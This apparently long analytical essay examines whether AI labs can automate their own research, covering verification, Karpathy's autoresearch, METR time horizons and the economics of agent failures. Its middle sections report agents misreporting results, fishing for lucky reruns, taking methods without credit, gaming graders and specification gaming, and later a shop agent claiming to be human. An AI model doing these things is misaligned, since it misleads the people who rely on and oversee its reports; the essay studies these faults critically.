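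In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

The models showed other faults on the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which complicates any plan to have models check their own or each other's research.

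A pilot experiment in the October round shows how such a fault could mislead a lab. GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and limit how much text each could produce. It set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. One of Owen's interviewees had feared much the same thing.

### What the test means for each side

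This is much better evidence for the pessimists' view than company surveys are. Epoch AI's staff know AI models well, gave them the background they needed, and didn't have to work around a forty-year-old database, but the models still fell short. So an employer's bad habits can't fully explain AI's failures, at least on open-ended work.

In the rough calculation for company returns, failure at well-prepared companies raised an undecided person's estimate to 64%, and failure at work that also has quick, reliable tests raised it to 82%. Epoch AI's test belongs near 64%, because its staff had to grade the results by hand and the model had no score to check its work against along the way. "Failure" also includes work that met most of the requirements but needed an editor.

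People who think AI research is an exception can reply that these tasks are research but not model-building. Epoch AI did not ask the models to make a training program run faster or lower an error score. Some of the tasks, such as designing a chart in the house style, look more like communications work. In October the models did best at coding and data analysis, which both matter a great deal in a lab. They had also become good enough at one basic charting task that Epoch AI removed it from the test and partly automated it.

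The 17-point gap shows that two models can look equally capable on standard benchmarks and differ a lot on real work, so benchmark scores alone are a weak basis for forecasting automated research. But the gap also suggests that some labs are closer than others to developing the missing abilities. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82% between them, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. With so few tasks, some of that difference may be luck, and GDPx ranks the same two November models in the opposite order.

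Tests on AI research give the pessimists some support. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reports that agents still struggle with such research. In an experiment by Owen and Bye, agents' best attempts to invent a training method achieved 15% of the improvement human researchers had made. So on open-ended projects, models that fail at office work also fail at research.

The answer is different for well-defined tasks, and the kind of task seems to matter more than the kind of employer. The same model can write good analysis code and then misread the results, or get a client's tax position right and miss the deadline. Insurers and AI labs both have well-defined and less defined work. The case that AI research is an exception therefore depends largely on how much of it a lab can turn into tasks with a clear goal and a reliable check.

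## Is AI research easier to check than other work?

A quick, reliable check helps AI both in training and in use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the task is to fix a bug, the score can be 1 if the repaired program passes all of the software's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to read the code, so a lab can repeat the process as often as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback.

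After training, an agent can use a check to find a good answer by trial and error, keeping only the changes that improve the score. Most of its ideas can be bad as long as the check filters them out. An agent handling the burst-pipe claim can't work this way, because it has no score it could use to pick the right settlement out of twenty possible ones.

A model may be able to apply what it learns in training to tasks whose results can't be checked, but trial and error works only if there is a way to check results on the specific task.

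The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, connected ease of checking with ease of automation in 2025. He started from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check the solution at a glance. Other tasks are the reverse: checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every solvable task that is easy to check. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists his five conditions for an easy check:

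- There is an objectively right or better answer.
- Each check takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The result has little noise and closely follows the real quality of the answer.
- The score ranks answers by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

People can change how well a task meets these conditions. A competition mathematics problem becomes easy to check once someone has written down the answer, and a program becomes easy to check once someone has written thorough tests for it.

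The pace of progress fits Wei's law fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. But labs had also deliberately focused on those subjects, so ease of checking may not fully explain the speed-up.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch is the clearest working example of trial and error in AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released it in March 2026. It gives an agent a small language model to improve and lets the agent run experiments on its own.

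The agent may edit one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model's design and its training procedure. Another file prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must leave it alone. A third holds a person's instructions in plain English. Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy autoresearch explained* describes how each round goes:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training program.
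2. It decides what to change, such as the number of examples the model processes at once, and edits the program.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the score, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. Lower is better.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The experiments are comparable because each one trains a model for the same five minutes. If a change helps the model learn more from each example but slows training, the extra learning has to make up for the model seeing fewer examples in that time.

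Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026). About 97% of the experiments produced nothing worth keeping. That failure rate would be disastrous for an agent that pays insurance claims, but Karpathy's failed experiments only used up some computing time. When he applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

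Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that labs had used for years to tune models automatically. Those methods mostly try random or evolutionary variations. Karpathy answered that his agent is far more powerful because it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

He expects every leading lab to do the same on a larger scale, with many agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to bigger ones. He admits that a lab's training code is far larger than his 630 lines, but calls making the method work at that scale "just engineering". He also thinks a group of agents can improve metrics outside AI labs, including "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

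Karpathy had already chosen the score, the data and the time limit, which a research project would normally leave open. The agent also did not have to decide whether a better model trained for five minutes was worth having.

### Which parts of research have a quick check?

The sparse attention project from the beginning raises questions that differ enormously in how easily a researcher can answer them.

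| Question | How to check | Speed and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new code run faster? | Time both versions | Seconds or minutes, with little noise |
| Does a small model predict text better? | Train it and compare error scores | Minutes to days, with some noise |
| Will the gain survive in a much larger model? | Train larger models | Days to months, at great expense |
| Is the method new and worth publishing? | Ask experts | Days or more, and experts disagree |
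| Does a good safety result mean the model is safe? | No agreed check | Unknown |

Autoresearch covers the top two rows, but even there a better score may not mean a better product. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects agents to be good at lowering a single error score, but notes that higher measured accuracy has long failed to guarantee a model that people find more useful. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Much of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last few per cent on one skill without damaging others.

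If a lab combined its measures into a single score for an agent to improve, somebody would have to decide how much a gain in mathematics is worth compared with a loss in writing. The agent might also sacrifice any skill that the score left out.

Scale is a harder problem. In the three months of a full training run, an agent could do about 26,000 five-minute experiments one after another. No lab can search by trial and error at full size, so labs need small experiments that predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

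Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much of the progress in training methods depends on ideas that only work at large scale. A search among small models would discard those ideas. If sparse attention helped only models above a certain size, for example, an agent running five-minute tests would reject it every time. Davidson takes METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility.

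Expert review is an inconsistent check on whether research is new and important. In two experiments, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

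Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the submissions' human authors to grade the resulting papers because those authors knew the questions unusually well. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

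The agents did have feedback, because Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, and over dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they had already written. They could tell from a low review score that the paper was bad, but they could not use the scores to test hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that helped, as agents can with the score in autoresearch.

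Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, but both models are older than the best ones now commercially available.

Safety research has some of the hardest questions to check. If a model refuses to help with sabotage in all 500 trials of a safety test, it may be safe, it may have detected the test, or the test may have been too easy to expose the problem. The score would be the same in each case. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

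### An open-ended project with a score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval combines an open-ended question with a measurable result. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. The agents had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments, read the results and decide when to stop. Epoch AI could then measure how much the new method improved the model.

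For comparison, Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI processor) to beat a strong existing method. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

The results are shares of the improvement that SDPO made over the existing method:

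share = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, Sol's would have scored 53.5. Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the share dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

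Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. The records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or already existed.

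Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 still fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

These later tests fit poorly with a simple version of Wei's law. Rebuilding a known method has a clear target and a measurable result, but the agents still couldn't fully do it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. However, InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention for comparison, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

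### How chance can look like a discovery

Two training runs with the same method rarely get the same score, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the training data. Suppose an existing method's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, so most runs score between 49 and 51.

An agent now invents a method that makes no difference at all. One run of it should score about 50. But if the agent runs it ten times and reports only the best score, that score will be about 51.5 on average, since the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented example above, 1.5 points would be 15% of SDPO's gain. (Sol's actual 15% excludes the gains from reruns.)

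| Runs of a useless method | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 51.2 |
| 10 | 51.5 |
| 100 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 53.2 |

There is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten runs beats the average by a full point. An agent can therefore report a false improvement without intending to deceive, just by trying many useless variations and keeping the one with the best score. A search like autoresearch runs the same risk. Karpathy's test on a larger model is valuable because the agent had not used that model to choose its changes. If all 20 changes had been flukes, there would have been no reason to expect an 11% speed-up.

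The remedy is to rerun the winning method and ignore the score that made it the winner. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, in which the testers ran every solution 200 times. Averaging 200 runs cuts the random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

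A lab can afford to repeat a test of a new method many times on a model that trains in seconds. For a large language model, even ten repeats may cost more than the lab would save by using the method. The checks therefore become slower and noisier as experiments approach the size that matters most to a lab.

### When agents game the check

Repeating runs until one scores well by chance is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) argues that automated research is especially prone to reward hacking because research goals are often vague and agents have many possible actions and broad permission to change code and files.

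*BAITBENCH* plants shortcuts in three small machine learning tasks. In one, some test examples are nearly identical to examples in the training data, so a model can score well by memorising. In another, the data contain no useful pattern, and an honest agent should report that it found nothing.

Some research benchmarks have shortcuts that nobody planted. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined the grading of tasks from two such benchmarks and found a different way to exploit each task it lists. One task asks for a method that teaches an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones. The score can't distinguish a classifier that remembers everything from one that never learned the new material, so a method that teaches it nothing ties with a respectable published one. Another grader has the best-of-ten mistake built in, because it takes the highest of several scores,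 including one from each repeat of the experiment, and compares it with a single reference score.

A stronger agent finds real improvements more easily, but it may also find more of these flaws. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the same model set the record in the image contest and exploited the wording of the task. If the lab doesn't know which has happened, a person has to check. Owen and Bye had to check each of the agents' results by hand, which takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

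### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software tests are among the best checks available, and labs rely on them heavily. But they mostly check whether a program works correctly now. Developers also want to know whether colleagues can understand the code and whether it will cause problems when someone changes it later.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers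 had needed for the whole task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date. METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), tested five models released between 2024 and late 2025. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

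Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, and the models' success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the automatic one. Maintainers rejected some code for its style, and some because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

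Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* notes that the models' 50% time horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 when their code must satisfy maintainers rather than just pass tests. The gap is about 2.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate for METR's latest software tasks, the models' ability to write acceptable code would lag their ability to pass tests by only nine or ten months. METR found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, which would make the delay longer.

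The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR expected that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

A maintainer's approval is also only a rough guide to quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 proposed changes, in which a contributor's connections with the maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of code quality after the merge.

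### Can labs build better checks?

People can make tasks easier to check, so a flaw in today's tests need not last. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes 303 repair tasks from 75 open-source projects and adds requirements like those a reviewer would raise. For example, about half the tasks have requirements about how the program should report errors.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asking more than 20 maintainers to turn their own standards into 150 graded tasks, each of which took more than 40 hours. Automatic tests check whether the code works. Another program checks that the agent's own tests fail on the old, faulty code, since a test that passes on broken code is useless. An AI reviewer judges qualities such as readability. The maintainers also tried to get deliberately bad solutions past their own grading, and closed the gaps they found.

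One FrontierCode task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The result looks the same on the screen, so the code would pass an ordinary test, but FrontierCode's grading catches the mistake. If a developer later sends warnings to a different place, only the first line of this one will go there.

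Opus 4.8 was the best model in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Labs have released several stronger models since. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, but low scores for the models that such agents run on do little to promote it.

Old checks can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests may reject another that works equally well. It adds that better models have made such flaws easier to find.

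If AI reviewers become reliable enough, labs could also use their scores to train models. METR made this point in 2025 about documentation and code quality, which ordinary tests can't measure. Labs could then apply reinforcement learning to much of the work that now depends on human judgement. But if a reviewer scored its own output above better work by people, as models did in Epoch AI's test, training on its scores would pass that bias on to the model.

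Progress has been fast where good checks exist. In the image contest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule by about a tenth. Fable then set a new record. Labs can reasonably expect similar progress on other parts of research as they find ways to score them. A 40-hour grading scheme for a coding task is practical, but to find out whether a method will still help at a hundred times the scale, a lab may have no better check than an expensive training run.

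### Office work that is just as easy to check

Some work outside AI labs is also easy to check. Every month, a bookkeeper at the insurer compares the company's records with its bank statement. If the records show $48,200 and the bank shows $47,950, the bookkeeper has to explain the $250 difference. The cause might be a $200 payment that the bank has received but not yet added to the balance, plus a $50 fee that nobody recorded. An agent could do this work on a copy of the accounts, with the unexplained difference as its score. A computer can calculate that score instantly, as often as needed.

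An agent could also cheat by entering $250 as a "miscellaneous expense", which would bring the difference to zero but leave the accounts wrong. Even an honest agent might find two mistakes that happen to add up to the right amount and miss the real cause. The bookkeeper needs a stricter check, perhaps requiring a document for every correction, just as the maintainers needed more than a passing test. METR suspects that benchmarks of office work also overstate how useful agents are in practice.

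Other companies can use the same search methods as the labs. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained with internal company data. He reported a 19% improvement after it ran 37 experiments overnight, according to Kahn.

Failures at bookkeeping with orderly records would therefore be much better evidence about AI research than failures at claims handling.

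An insurer could also make claims decisions easier to check. It could pay its best handlers to independently settle the same thousand old cases, discard the cases they disagreed on, and use the rest to train and test an agent. The handlers might all miss the same things, and the old files would not include new kinds of fraud, but the agent would get far more feedback than it does now.

A lab has a stronger reason than the insurer to pay for such checks, because it can reuse an agent's discovery as well as the agent. If an agent finds a way to train models 11% faster, the lab can use it for every later model until something better replaces it. The insurer can reuse the agent that reconciled a bank statement, but next month's statement will have different errors. The lab can therefore afford to spend much more on finding out whether a discovery is real.

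## Do errors on long tasks cost research as much as they cost a business?

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

An agent that can repair its mistakes does much better. If it catches half of them before they do harm, only one step in 200 ruins the task, and it completes 100 steps about 61% of the time. Some mistakes are hard to repair, though. An agent handling the burst-pipe claim can correct a misspelt name whenever it notices, but if it opens the wrong policy at the start, most of its later work is useless.

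This arithmetic is the same for a lab and an insurer. What may differ is the price each pays for a failed attempt.

### The constant-hazard model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord explained METR's early results with one assumption: an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has got. A minute here means the amount of work a skilled person does in a minute. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. The chance of success is

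success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If T is 27 hours, the formula gives these limits for higher success rates:

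| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

An agent with even odds of completing a 27-hour task, which is more than three working days, would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than half an hour. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will take about 22 months to reach 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks. A user who can tolerate failure half the time could give agents such tasks nearly two years before a user who needs 99% reliability.

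### Where the formula goes wrong

METR also publishes 80% horizons. According to Ord's formula, they should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

Ord used the first pair of figures himself, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the second. The third is METR's estimate from February 2026, which is uncertain. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, and Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, then gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the formula's predictions are too optimistic for all three models, and by more for the later ones.

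Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure is constant throughout the task, while a k below 1 gives a curve that looks as though the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6. The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

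| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 8.7 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 108 hours | 6% | 20% |

This supports the case that AI research is an exception. Agents do worse than Ord's original formula predicts on short tasks, where a business may need near-perfect results, and better on very long ones, where a lab might accept a low success rate. The estimated 99% horizon falls from 23 minutes to under a minute and a half, but the new estimate is little more than a guess. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

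For people, Hamilton's k is about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks. Ord had suggested in 2025 that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the pattern could come from mixing people of different abilities.

A mixture of tasks can produce the same illusion for AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 100 hours on easy ones, and half the tasks are hard. It fails about 25% of the tasks in the first hour but only 17% of the remaining tasks in the second, because it has already failed half of the hard ones. The overall risk falls even though the risk within each task stays the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like Hamilton's can't even rule out a risk that rises during each task.

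Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In all four experiments, which used two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason not to predict an agent's success on a six-week project from its success when given only the first day's work.

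### What METR's 27 hours means

METR had run short of difficult tasks by early 2026. Its previous set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is a big change from the results on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. With two hours for each task, the best agents of that time scored about four times as high as human experts. But the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several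 attempts.

METR's newer results on the open-ended tasks are weaker but improving. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

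A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire. Somebody who already knew the project would probably need less time, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace 27 hours of an employee's work.

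The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other. Better timings are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars.

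The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

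Success rates on the everyday work of AI labs seem to be much lower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal tasks. Its ratios imply 80% horizons (the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time) of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For an agent with METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's original formula gives an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, more than 40 times OpenAI's figure.

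Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. That could matter a great deal at this success rate, because if nobody could do a fifth of the tasks as stated, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. But the labs' figures are still evidence against expecting METR's 27 hours to carry over directly to a researcher's daily work.

### Agents that run a shop

Running a small business is a good test of how errors build up, because the individual jobs are easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay fees. The agents could do each job, but their performance often deteriorated over a long run. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered.

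The second version of the test lasts a simulated year. In a variant called Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes these tests, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. For example, an agent that buys too many drinks in March may have no money for snacks in April.

Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but saw ways to fix most of the failures.

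Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, ran the business with better tools, and it added locations in New York and London. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder, but the agents still made legal errors and strange decisions, and people could still manipulate them. Because the tools changed along with the models, the profit doesn't show how much the models had improved. Both models are much weaker than those now on sale.

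Profit is a clear measure of a shop's success, so the lack of a clear measure can't explain these failures. But the profit is known only late, and the agent gets only one try. When an experiment in Karpathy's autoresearch fails to improve the score, the agent restores the previous version of the program, whereas Claudius couldn't take back the tungsten cubes it had sold.

### Cheap failures and expensive ones

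How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its failures cost. If an attempt costs c, a success is worth V, a failure does damage L and the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth making when

p × V > c + (1 − p) × L

Suppose an experiment costs a lab $50, a useful discovery is worth $10,000, and a failed experiment does no damage beyond its cost. The lab gains on average if more than one experiment in 200 succeeds. Suppose also that an agent at the insurer costs almost nothing to run and saves $40 of a handler's time on each claim it gets right, while a wrong decision costs $2,000 in overpayments and complaints. The agent has to be right more than 98% of the time to save the insurer money. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent too unreliable for the insurer could still be profitable for the lab. In medicine the damage is worse, because a wrong diagnosis may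 injure a patient before anyone notices.

Even failures that cost little add up when the task is long. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent needs an average of 2^(t/T) attempts per success, where t is the task's length and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Agent economics* uses this model to argue that the cost of a success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labour grows only in proportion to it. If so, making models cheaper would help much less than making them more reliable.

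An agent with a 27-hour horizon needs two attempts on average to complete a 27-hour task, and 1,024 to complete a 270-hour project, which is nearly seven working weeks. If k is 0.6, the project takes only about 16 attempts, so the case against letting agents attempt whole projects depends heavily on which curve is right.

A lab can avoid most of this extra work by checking results along the way. If it divides the 270 hours into ten equal stages and repeats each stage until the result passes a reliable check, it needs about 20 stage attempts in total, which is as much work as two complete projects instead of 1,024. Autoresearch has such a check every five minutes.

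An insurer could also split the processing of a claim into stages, but it might need a person to check each one. If the agent has already wrongly refused the claim, a second attempt will not undo the harm to the customer.

### How much repeated attempts can help

Suppose an agent succeeds at a research task 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

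The lab benefits only if it can recognise the successful attempt. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are good, and a checker accepts all 20 but also accepts 5% of the 80 bad ones. Four of the 24 accepted results are then bad, or one in six.

The same checker does worse on harder tasks, because there are more bad results for it to miss:

| Agent's success rate | Wrong results among those accepted, if 5% of bad ones pass | If 0.5% of bad ones pass |
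|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 9% |
| 1% | 83% | 33% |

An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries can still be useful, but only with a very good checker. Karpathy's agent had a success rate nearly that low, at 3%. A second check helps only if it catches bad results the first one misses. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of bad results would together miss only 0.25%.

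The 89% also holds only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Attempts often aren't independent, because an agent that lacks a piece of knowledge on the first attempt will still lack it on the tenth. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

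If we assume GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on the mixed third of tasks, it succeeds half the time overall. If it had that chance on every task, ten independent attempts at a task would almost certainly include a success. But GPT-5 always fails on a third of the tasks, so even with ten attempts at each, it solves only about 67% of them.

The pattern holds more widely. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. In the extreme case, where an agent solves 20% of tasks every time and the rest never, retrying would leave its success rate at 20%.

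Retrying may be more useful on tasks near the limit of what the best models can do. METR's earlier set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A lab that could pick out the good attempts might therefore have completed ten more of them than a lab that needed the agent to succeed every time.

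A lab can also vary its attempts by using several models or giving each agent a different starting idea. That won't help with a weakness that all the models share.

### Research failures that are expensive

Some tasks are expensive whether they succeed or fail. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the example of using AI to move a big ship from one place to another. In AI research, full training runs are similarly expensive, so a lab can't make ten attempts at a three-month run and keep the best.

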